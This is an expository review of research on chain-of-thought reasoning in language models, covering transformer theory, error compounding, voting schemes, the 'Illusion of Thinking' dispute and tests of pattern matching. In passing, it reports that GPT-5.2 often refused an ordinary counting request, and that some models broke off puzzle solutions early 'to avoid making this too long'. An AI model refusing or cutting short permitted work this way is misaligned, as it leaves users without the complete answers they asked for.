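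Li and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits. With T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Each token is the output of one gate. The transformer looks up the values that the next gate needs, applies AND, OR or NOT, and writes the result. The circuit can be very deep, because each written value goes back in at the bottom layer as ordinary input, however many steps it took to compute.

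This theorem's setup makes the transformer's task easier, though. It allows a different network for each input length, and it stores the circuit's wiring plan in the numbers that mark each position in the text. The network therefore never has to determine the next step, as a model doing column addition must. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer is closer to a general procedure in this respect, since one network handles inputs of every length.

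### How short can a chain be?

Some problems require a long chain of thought, at least in a simplified transformer where each attention head looks at exactly one position. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. Their simplest example is parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. A chain can solve it by recording the parity so far after every digit. They prove that no chain can be fundamentally shorter, because its length must grow in proportion to the input. They prove the same for multiplying numbers, finding a median and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

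The proof shows that fixing a well-chosen part of the input can make every attention head attend only to that part. If the chain is short, a large share of the digits then has no effect on the answer. But parity depends on every digit, so the answer must sometimes be wrong. For problems that a finite-state machine can solve, this kind of transformer needs either no chain or one at least proportional to the length of the input, and the cups problem needs the long chain.

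Amiri and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on strings of up to 500 digits. The models still succeeded when the chain kept only every second or third step, but failed when it skipped many more steps.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, use a different simplification. They limit how much information can pass from one part of the text to the rest while the model produces one token. Under this limit, three problems need chains at least proportional to the input:

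- majority: whether a string has more 1s than 0s
- triplet matching: whether two numbers in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of some fixed number
- reachability: whether a path leads from one point of a network to another

Some problems that need a chain can be solved with a shorter one. In "pointer chasing", each entry in a list gives the position of the next entry to visit, and following ten pointers takes ten tokens even if the list has thousands of entries.

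They then gave their three problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with inputs of 5 to 101 items (for reachability, points in the network). With reasoning switched off, its accuracy quickly fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it got nearly everything right, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly in proportion to problem size. A model with a fixed cap on the length of its reasoning would therefore fail on large enough problems of this kind, whatever style of reasoning it used. The growth in tokens affects how much computation the method needs, and so whether it is the best one, but not whether it works.

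The two sets of bounds differ on which problems are hard. Parity needs a long chain in the model that Amiri and colleagues use, but only a single step in Tomlinson and colleagues' model. Majority needs a long chain in Tomlinson and colleagues' model, although a single gate computes it in TC⁰. These results are compatible because each group simplifies the transformer differently, but none of the bounds can be taken as a fact about GPT-5.2. Its failure on majority without reasoning is consistent with the information limit, but also with a network that could do the task in one pass and never learned to.

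Something similar happens with parity. It belongs to TC⁰, and some idealised transformers can compute it in one pass, but real ones consistently fail to learn it on long strings without a chain. Amiri and colleagues cite Hahn and Rofin's explanation that flipping any single digit flips the answer, and a transformer can be that sensitive only if its weights are set so precisely that a small change to them ruins the result. Training rarely finds such settings. With a chain, each step depends on only a few tokens, and the difficulty mostly goes away. A chain can therefore help even where one pass would be enough in principle.

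### Linking things never seen together

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) examine why reasoning improves answers even though it brings in no new data. Their experiment on learning uses fuzzy knowledge, in the form of probabilities. They suggest that reasoning helps because experience is local. Things that affect each other tend to turn up together, while distant things rarely do. For example, an encyclopedia's page on France gives its capital, and the page on Paris describes the climate, but perhaps no page mentions the climate of France's capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use what it knows about Paris to describe that climate.

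Suppose that A affects C only by way of B. A model has often seen A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. It has learned that P(B|A) = 0.9, meaning that B is true in 90% of the cases where A is. It has also learned that P(C|B) = 0.8 and P(C|not B) = 0.1. Then

P(C|A) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

No example in the training data contains this number. A model that answers immediately can use little besides the overall frequency of C, which is 45% if B is true half the time.

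The researchers built artificial worlds of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, with random links between them. They trained a small transformer on a million samples from each world. Each sample showed only a neighbourhood of closely linked variables, and 25 pairs of variables with a strong but indirect connection never appeared together. The researchers then tested the model on those pairs. It either answered immediately or first generated values for other variables it selected.

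The model's estimates were much more accurate when it wrote down other variables first. A single chain can't give 0.73 because it has to treat B as either true or false, so it ends at 0.8 or 0.1. The researchers therefore averaged ten chains. The model did about as well choosing its own steps as it did when they supplied the ideal ones. Writing down irrelevant variables didn't help, so the gain didn't come from writing alone. When the model answered immediately, its estimates were close to the target's overall frequency, like the 45% above.

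The effect disappeared under three conditions:

- When each sample showed nearly all the variables, writing steps was no better than answering directly, even though the 25 pairs still never appeared together. Perhaps the few variables that matter are hard to pick out among a hundred.
- When the neighbourhoods grouped variables that had little to do with each other, the model didn't learn reliable links, so it had nothing to chain together.
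- When the two variables had often appeared together in training, the direct answer was already close to perfect.

This is good evidence for the iteration thesis, and in one respect better than the computability theorems, because nobody built exact rules into the network or trained it on a worked chain from one member of a held-out pair to the other. Each step was a statistical association of the kind people dismiss as pattern matching, and together the steps gave correct estimates that the model could not produce directly. The reasoning was still very simple. The model had to pass through the right variables, but it never had to invent a concept, apply a rule to a new kind of object or detect its own mistakes.

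In the experiment, chaining steps also required less training data than memorising every connection. The model that learned from neighbourhoods and wrote out steps became accurate after about 120 million tokens of training. A model that saw all the variables together, including the 25 pairs, needed more than three times as much training to do as well by answering directly. Prystawski and colleagues did not compare chaining with other methods, such as a program that works out the links and then calculates the probabilities exactly.

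### Learning from worked steps

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) examines what a model could learn if the training data showed every step. It considers one of the simplest predictors, which multiplies each earlier token by a weight, adds up the results and picks the token with the highest score. In a single step, this predictor can't compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs a and b is 1. But it can in two steps, each using a weighted sum. It first writes an intermediate token c, which is 1 if a and b are both 1 and 0 otherwise. Then it outputs 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1.

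Malach proves that this works in general. For any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which even this simple predictor can learn that function. The theorem's significance is limited because whoever writes the texts must already have a procedure for calculating the function and spell out its intermediate steps.

Malach acknowledges that the predictor needs intermediate tokens and proposes measuring their number as "length complexity". Adding these tokens can greatly reduce the training needed. In one version of the parity problem, the learner must tell whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, but only some of the digits count and the learner doesn't know which. For strings of n digits, standard training methods that see only the answers need a number of steps that grows like 2ⁿ, or about a billion for 30 digits. With about log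 n intermediate tokens in each example, the simple predictor learns the task efficiently.

Malach also trained a network without attention heads to multiply four-digit numbers, using texts that broke the school method into tiny steps. The network got 96.9% of unseen pairs exactly right. A much larger transformer that other researchers had trained for arithmetic scored the same, and GPT-4 got 5.3%. Malach concludes that much of the power of language models comes from training on steps, whatever the design of the network. The comparison with GPT-4 adds little, since GPT-4 had no such special training. The network also got 3.1% of the pairs wrong, even though it had trained on three-quarters of all pairs of four-digit numbers, with full working. A program that follows the school method would have made no mistakes.

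Malach's theory allows a different predictor at each step, so the number of examples it calls for grows with the length of the chain. Real language models use the same weights throughout. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, build this into their theory, and compare a learner that sees whole chains with one that sees only questions and final answers. They describe the flexibility of a family of predictors by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which the family can assign yes and no in every possible combination. For chains of T steps, the number of examples needed grows

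- at most like d × log T, if the learner sees the chains
- up to d × T, if it sees only the answers

For a chain of 1,000 steps, log T is about 10, so the difference can be around a hundredfold. A visible chain of T steps gives a learner T separate examples of the same function. A learner that sees only the answer has to consider up to 2ᵀ routes by which a predictor might have reached it.

In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran have since removed the log T. If the learner sees whole chains, the number of examples it needs doesn't grow with their length. If it sees only answers, that number can grow at nearly any rate from not at all to proportional to T, depending on the family of predictors. These results count a prediction as correct if its final token is right. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses a stricter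 standard, counting a prediction as wrong if any token in the chain is wrong.

The gap in computing time may matter more than the gap in examples. Joshi and colleagues show that a family of simple predictors can be learned quickly from whole chains, but that no algorithm can learn it from answers alone in a reasonable time, assuming that certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. They also construct a family that can imitate any Turing machine. The number of examples needed to learn it depends on the length of the program and hardly at all on how long the program runs. In principle, a learner could therefore learn a short procedure from a modest number of worked examples and run it for far more steps than there were examples. Their construction has to look up what it last wrote at a given place, and they point out that attention is suited to this.

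Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, examine when writing steps is worth it at all. Suppose a model has learned single-digit products, multiplication by ten, and addition, but has never seen a problem like 7 × 26. A chain can turn this into questions that it knows:

- 7 × 2 = 14
- 10 × 14 = 140
- 7 × 6 = 42
- 140 + 42 = 182

They split the error of such a chain into two parts. Let g stand for the correct answers and f for the model's. Let q be the last question on the correct path (here 140 + 42) and q′ the last question on the path that the model actually takes. Then

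average error ≤ average distance from f(q′) to f(q) + average distance from f(q) to g(q)

The last term measures how well the model answers the final question if all the earlier steps were right. Writing steps helps because this term is small when the chain leads to questions like those in the training data. The other term measures the effect of mistakes in earlier steps. If the model calculates 7 × 2 as 15, it will go on to add 150 + 42 and answer 192 instead of 182. The addition is correct, but the error has grown from 1 to 10. Zhang and colleagues prove that such errors can stay bounded, grow steadily or grow exponentially, depending on how sensitive each step is to earlier mistakes.

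Their formula assumes a rule that turns each answer into the next question. A language model has no separate rule for this, so it must also predict the next question, such as which column to add next in an addition problem.

### From possible to actual

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs arithmetic that becomes more precise as the text gets longer, attention that ignores everything except the best matches, and a small change to the standard design. Real transformers use fixed-size numbers, usually 16 or 32 bits, and attention that spreads some weight over near-matches. Li and colleagues assume fixed-size numbers, which make a single pass even weaker. It can't compute parity on long strings, but a long enough chain of written steps makes up for this weakness. The benefit of writing steps therefore doesn't depend on unlimited precision. Both results still assume ideally chosen weights.

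The proofs about what a single pass can't do apply only to inputs that are long enough, so a model with many layers may still handle every list of swaps that a user is likely to type. For the cups, the proof also depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If that conjecture is false, a fixed-depth solution exists, though training might never find it.

The learning theorems mostly assume that the data contain the right steps. This is reasonable for school arithmetic, where anyone can generate millions of worked examples, but much less reasonable for research mathematics, where published proofs leave out the false starts and often the reasons for trying something. Prystawski and colleagues' models needed only overlapping local facts, but in their small world the right route followed from the statistics, whereas a mathematician usually has to find it. Training by trial and error, which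 these theorems don't cover, is one way to get steps that nobody has written down.

A model also doesn't always use a procedure that would work. Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and asked it to say whether a string had more 1s than 0s by counting them one at a time. It often refused, or gave a wrong total without counting step by step. With hidden reasoning on, it got nearly all such questions right.

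## Do small errors ruin long chains of steps?

A model that follows the right procedure can still make mistakes, and a longer chain gives it more chances to. In a debate in March 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this dooms "autoregressive" models, which write one token at a time. The Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* records a short version of his argument: if each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun added that training can make e smaller but can't remove the problem.

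The same formula works for steps of any size. If each step is right with probability p, then

P(all n steps right) = pⁿ

At p = 0.99, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about 0.004% of the time, or once in 23,000 tries.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round and ask how long a chain can get before its chance of success drops to one half. The answer is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps:

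| Chance that a step is right | Steps at even odds | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single questions, but it lets a model complete chains of steps ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. So even if LeCun's formula describes language models exactly, long chains are still possible, and the formula can be used to calculate how reliable each step has to be.

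The formula also assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, that errors are independent, and that no error can be repaired. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) points out in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats whether the assumptions hold as a question for experiments, especially in systems where a verifier checks the work.

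Small errors do much less harm if the model can fix them. Suppose a model slips on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten slips. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an uncorrected error, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds 37% of the time instead of 0.004%. If it fixes 99 out of 100, the figure is 90%. LeCun's definition arguably allows for this, because a wrong line followed by "wait, that should be 14" has not left the tree of correct answers if the model can still finish correctly. But then e is not the rate of visible mistakes and can't be worked out by counting them. In some tasks, mistakes can't be repaired. If the answer is a list of moves in a puzzle, one illegal move makes the list wrong whatever comes after it.

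### When one error leads to the next

Sinha and colleagues tested long chains of steps on a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns common five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

Nearly all the models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without a chain of thought, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant success rate of about 95.5% per turn would give the same result, but the actual rate fell as the conversation went on.

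The decline could occur because longer text is harder to handle, or because the model's earlier mistakes lead to new ones. To test the second explanation, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more new mistakes the models made, and larger models were just as susceptible to this effect.

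Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that it comes from how models learn. Training rewards a model for continuing a text in the most likely way, and a page of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. This is a weakness of fuzzy matching that an exact rule for addition does not have. It also means the errors are not independent, because one mistake makes the next more likely.

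Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. One reason may be that reinforcement learning trained them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Another may be that they started each turn without their old chains of thought and did not refer back to earlier answers in the new ones. Ordinary models improved when the researchers removed the old turns from the text, which gives the second explanation some support. Telling those models to check their own work helped less reliably.

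The researchers then gave the models many words at once and looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 and other large models handled at most six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, handled more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 2,176. GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps by the pⁿ formula.

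That figure shows that the models of 2025 were already far from the case where small errors ruin a long chain, but the task is easier than most. Addition works in any order, so a model can sum the list in separate groups, and an error in one group does not affect the others. In the cups problem, each step needs the result of the one before it.

### Outvoting errors

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann studied how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts. His remedy was to do each operation several times and take a majority vote. If each try is right with probability 0.99 and the tries are independent, a majority of three is wrong only when at least two of them are:

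3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Over 1,000 steps, that raises the chance of success from 0.004% to about 74%. A majority of five takes five times the work of a single attempt, but it is wrong only about once in 100,000 steps, which raises the chance of success to about 99%.

The vote has to happen at every step. If a thousand-step run is completely right only once in 23,000 tries, voting on a few complete runs is unlikely to help. Sinha and colleagues may have got only marginal gains from majority voting because their models had to add up a whole list before the votes were counted.

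Voting also fails when the errors are correlated, meaning that different tries tend to go wrong in the same place. Suppose a model is almost perfect on 999 steps but gets the remaining one wrong 60% of the time. A majority of three gets that step wrong 65% of the time, a majority of five 68%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Adding votes makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, and on this step that answer is wrong. With many votes, the chain will nearly always fail, even though the model's average error rate is less than one in 1,000 steps.

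### A million moves without a mistake

The largest test of voting used the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, is small and has no special training for reasoning. The researchers called it separately for each move, giving it the current position and the previous move, and it answered with the next move and the resulting position. Software repeated each call until one answer had come up three more times than any other. All the moves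 were correct.

If the right answer competes with a single wrong one and k is the lead required, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p = 0.99, voting with a required lead of three would complete the million moves only about 34% of the time, compared with 99% for a lead of four. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long chains need only a few more votes per step than short ones. GPT-4.1 mini made an error in about one in 1,000 answers of normal length, so a lead of three was enough.

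The researchers and their software supplied a good deal from outside:

- the strategy, which every prompt spelled out: if the last move wasn't of the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise; otherwise make the only legal move that leaves it alone
- the division of the task into single moves
- the memory, since software passed each new position to the next call
- the vote count, the rejection of suspicious answers and the decision to stop

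The model itself only had to apply one rule to one position. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer does much the same when it simulates a Turing machine, except that in this experiment ordinary software maintained the tape. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not insight. They also report that language models usually propose the same strategy when not given one, so supplying it may have mattered less than dividing up the work.

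In a preliminary experiment, the models also divided up the work. Some calls to GPT-4.1 mini split a multiplication into smaller problems, others solved those problems, and others voted on the results. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit by five-digit problem in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

The million moves show that unreliable steps can make a long, reliable chain. They are weaker evidence that a language model can reason at length by itself, and no evidence that using one is a good way to solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code can print the same moves almost for free. They chose the puzzle to measure reliability, and hope to apply the method to work that nobody can reduce to a few lines of code.

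Even here the errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves, but this happened much more often. It happened less when the software threw out very long or badly formatted answers, which were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One move needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for that move, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

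### Hard steps

Another puzzle, Checker Jumping, shows how much trouble correlated errors can cause. It starts with n red checkers and n blue ones in a row, with one empty space between the colours, and the player must swap the two colours by sliding and jumping checkers forwards. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so the puzzle is much shorter than the Tower of Hanoi.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, put the winning strategy in the prompt and made a new call to the model for each move, much as Meyerson and colleagues had. OpenAI's o4-mini rarely made mistakes on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers a side, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. It usually chose the right move but then miscopied the board, leaving out one red checker from a long unbroken row. GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of these errors,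 but they did not test this.

With 11 checkers a side, voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76%. With 12, voting raised it only from 0% to 16%, while Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD, reached 56%. When the votes on a move are split, LEAD prompts the model to write out the next eight moves instead of one, from both the current position and the previous one. It then counts the votes for the disputed move.

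The gain comes from starting a few moves before the hard one. With 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, and every time when it started two moves earlier. This looks like the reverse of self-conditioning, in which wrong lines in the text make the next line more likely to be wrong. A few correct lines make the next line more likely to be correct. Splitting a task into isolated steps protects the model from its old mistakes, but it also removes the benefit of earlier correct steps.

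LEAD uses far more tokens than simple voting. With 12 checkers a side, o4-mini used about 5.6 million tokens per attempt with LEAD, or 33,000 for each of the puzzle's 168 moves, compared with 1.3 million per attempt with simple voting. Combining different models might take fewer tokens than LEAD, because Pushkin and Abbé found that models mostly make errors on different moves.

### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

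Both puzzles became popular tests because of an Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on puzzles that they could gradually make harder. Besides the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, they used Blocks World, where the player rearranges stacks of blocks, and River Crossing. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The models could not use tools, and a simulator checked every move.

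On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. They failed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt included the full algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, since following an algorithm should take much less work than devising one. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented the results as further evidence that such models can't reason reliably beyond their training data.

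Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied in the same month, in a comment that Claude Opus mostly wrote. The reply has three main points:

- Some models stopped on purpose. One wrote that it would break off "to avoid making this too long", and the automatic scoring counted this as a failure.
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, but Shojaee and colleagues had tested such cases and marked the models wrong.
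- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. (Lawsen ran only a few trials.)

The point about River Crossing was right, and Shojaee and colleagues' revised paper leaves out those cases. It also leaves out Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, where the full list of moves might not fit in the output.

Neither change removes the collapse. Lawsen estimates that a list of moves for 12 disks fits within the limit, but most models failed before reaching nine. Lawsen suggests that the models misjudge how much room they have, which could explain answers that stop early but not illegal moves. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. In River Crossing, most models failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

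Lawsen's result with programs shows that the models can state the procedure, but it can support either side. Shojaee and colleagues reply that solutions to famous puzzles are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. Sinha and colleagues interpret the collapse as a failure of execution, not reasoning, because the models start out following the correct plan. Whether they are right depends on what "reasoning" means. Somebody who can explain long division but usually gets lost after forty lines understands the method but can't be relied on to carry out long calculations.

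The pⁿ formula helps show which of Apple's results need a special explanation. Suppose a model has a 1 in 200 chance of getting each move wrong. It would solve the Tower of Hanoi 86% of the time with five disks, 28% of the time with eight, and less than 1% of the time with ten, because the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk. A small, constant error rate would therefore produce a steep collapse, so the collapse alone does not show that the model has stopped following the algorithm.

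Other results don't fit a steady rate of random errors well. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with 12. It was nearly perfect on the 31 moves for five disks, yet usually went wrong after about four moves in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens. Its accuracy still collapsed, and it did slightly worse on eight disks than it had with the randomness (18% solved). So unlucky token choices were not the main cause, and at least some of the errors were systematic.

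Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. Lawsen argues that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi is a trivial decision, so a model may make more than 100 correct moves and still struggle with shorter planning problems. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment does not show which is right. If the first is right, the models depended more on familiar examples than on a general procedure, which is Kambhampati's view. He told Quanta Magazine that Apple had found the models' "inference horizon", or how far their training lets them follow steps, and that newer models have extended it unevenly.

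Two follow-up studies suggest that output limits don't fully explain the Tower of Hanoi results. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) divided the puzzle into a series of smaller problems so that Gemini 2.5 Pro never had to write the whole solution at once, but the model still struggled at around eight disks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six reasoning models on nine puzzles, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and three of the four puzzles Apple used. The models again did well on the easy levels and failed on the hard ones.

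The failures depended heavily on the puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to the sixth level of difficulty, but failed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 both solved. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the sixth level of Rubik's Cube. A model with one general method for keeping track of positions should perform more evenly, so these results are some evidence that the models use separate skills for separate puzzles.

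Utsho and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the sudden drops, because they assume that real algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually and that only pattern matching would collapse. But they also give the formula pⁿ for the Tower of Hanoi and note that it leads to a sharp collapse, so a system that really followed the algorithm with a small error rate would fail their test too. Their scoring also leaves Lawsen's objection partly open, because they counted answers cut off by the token budget as collapses and did not raise the budget for harder levels.

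Bubeck's claim that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem is harder to assess, because it came without figures for those models. The newest OpenAI model tested by Utsho and colleagues was GPT-5 Pro. The newest tested by Pushkin and Abbé was GPT-5.2, which they ran at low reasoning effort. Their results show that the weakness persisted in models newer than those in Apple's paper, but can't show whether OpenAI models later than GPT-5.2 still have it.

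## Do models learn a general procedure or match familiar cases?

A model that has learned a general procedure should handle unfamiliar problems about as well as familiar ones of the same difficulty, while a model that matches new problems to remembered ones should become less accurate as the problems become less familiar. Researchers test this by changing one thing about a problem, such as its numbers, wording, length or rule, and checking whether accuracy falls. Outsiders don't know what text the large commercial models learned from, so they have to guess which problems are unfamiliar. Researchers who train a small model from scratch know exactly what it has seen, but their results may not carry over to large models.

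### Pieces that can be swapped

The term "pattern matching" is usually too vague to predict when a model will fail. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines it precisely. Two fragments of text are interchangeable if the training data show both in the same contexts at least k times, with the same answer every time. Under this definition, a pattern matcher can solve a new problem only if a series of swaps between interchangeable fragments turns it into a problem from the training data.

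In their simplest task, the model sees three symbols and has to predict a fourth. The first two symbols select a hidden symbol from one table, and the hidden symbol and the third symbol select the answer from another. The researchers filled both tables at random. Suppose the training data include

- A B P → 7
- C D P → 7
- A B Q → 2
- C D Q → 2
- A B R → 9

but not C D R. The pairs A B and C D have given the same answer in two contexts, so a pattern matcher can swap them and answer 9. But suppose that E and F never appeared together in training. No swap leads from E F R to a known case, so the model has to guess. In the experiments, accuracy on such problems stayed at chance, about one in 50, however long the training went on.

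This second result is less damaging than it sounds, because even a perfect reasoner would have to guess the answer to E F R. The tables are random, so nothing in the data determines it. In real tasks, people can often go further by noticing a property of the operation. Someone who noticed that the order of the first two symbols never mattered could solve B A R without having seen B A before. Chang and colleagues count this as a different mechanism from pattern matching, and they designed their tasks to rule it out. Their experiments therefore measure what pattern matching can do on its own, and don't show whether large language models have other methods.

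Even within its limits, pattern matching needs a lot of data. With 50 symbols, 5,000 examples were enough to give every test problem at least one shared context supporting a swap. But a small model built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, needed about 20,000 examples, a third of all possible combinations, before it could solve the rest. It learned problems with many supporting contexts early in training, and those with only one or two much later. The matching is fuzzy in that the network comes to rely on a swap only as evidence for it builds up, even though the swap is either valid or not.

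Chang and colleagues prove that for n symbols the number of examples needed grows roughly like nᶜ, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

For k = 2 this gives 2.25, and they measured 2.26. Making the model about 20 times larger hardly changed the figure. The measured exponents imply that doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data needed by these amounts:

| Steps in the problem | Answering at once | Writing the hidden symbols first |
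|---|---|---|
| two | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| three | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| five | not reported | 3.5 |

When the model answers at once, the amount of data it needs grows faster for problems with more steps. When it writes out the hidden symbols, the amount grows at similar rates for problems of two, three and five steps, because the model can learn one look-up at a time. This supports the iteration thesis and fits the theorems about learning from visible chains.

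In another version of the task, the second symbol also feeds directly into the second step. The pairs A B and C D can therefore share a hidden symbol but lead to different answers, because B and D differ. The model did not become fully accurate within the normal training time, even when it had seen most of the possible combinations. After 36,000 passes through the data, it reached 96% accuracy, but it still represented the same hidden symbol differently depending on the second symbol.

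A chain of thought reduced the failures on this version but did not eliminate them. These failures are more informative than the one on E F R, because each step of the test problems had appeared in training and a plain look-up table for each step would have solved them all. Chang and colleagues suggest that the same weakness may partly explain why language models struggle with planning, where one fact often matters in several places.

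### Rotating and shifting letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used operations that follow a rule, so their models had something general to learn. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. The researchers trained small models to perform two operations in a row and write down the intermediate result, then tested them on combinations left out of the training data.

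The models were right every time on familiar combinations. But models that had learned "rotate, rotate", "rotate, shift" and "shift, rotate" got "shift, shift" right only 0.01% of the time. They had seen "shift" in both positions, but never twice in the same problem. This is very close to the failure Fodor and Pylyshyn described, in which a speaker understands "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John".

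The models wrote the intermediate word correctly but got the last step wrong. Zhao and colleagues think the models used the most similar combination of operations in the training data. Asked to rotate APPLE twice, such a model would write NCCYR, then shift instead of rotating, and answer CCYRN instead of APPLE. Models trained only on "rotate, shift" and asked for "shift, rotate" always wrote the wrong intermediate word but gave the right answer. The two operations give the same result in either order, so following the trained order still worked.

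Other changes caused similar trouble:

- Length: models trained on four-letter words failed on words of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to the familiar length.
- Number of steps: models failed when a problem had a number of operations that was missing from the training data.
- Format: a stray token in the prompt lowered accuracy, especially in the word or the names of the operations.

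When Zhao and colleagues gave the models a little extra training, with the missing combination making up about 15 in every 100,000 examples, the models quickly learned it. The researchers take this as a sign that the models depend on similar patterns in their data. The result also fits a more favourable view, that the models needed so few examples because they already had most of the parts of the procedure.

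They also prove a formula about unfamiliar problems:

error on the test ≤ error in training + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as training examples are added

Here B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the test problems differ from the training problems. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so it would still hold for a model that had learned the exact rule and made no errors at any value of Δ. Only the experiments can show that unfamiliar problems cause failures.

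One objection is that the training did little to favour a general procedure. With two operations and three combinations, a model can fit the data just as well by memorising each combination as by learning to apply any operation at any point. A large language model is trained on millions of instructions combined in different ways, so memorising each combination would be a much less efficient way to fit the data. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on their letter tasks and found similar trends. This helps answer the objection that the original models were too small, but does less to address the lack of variety, because the extra training was just as narrow.

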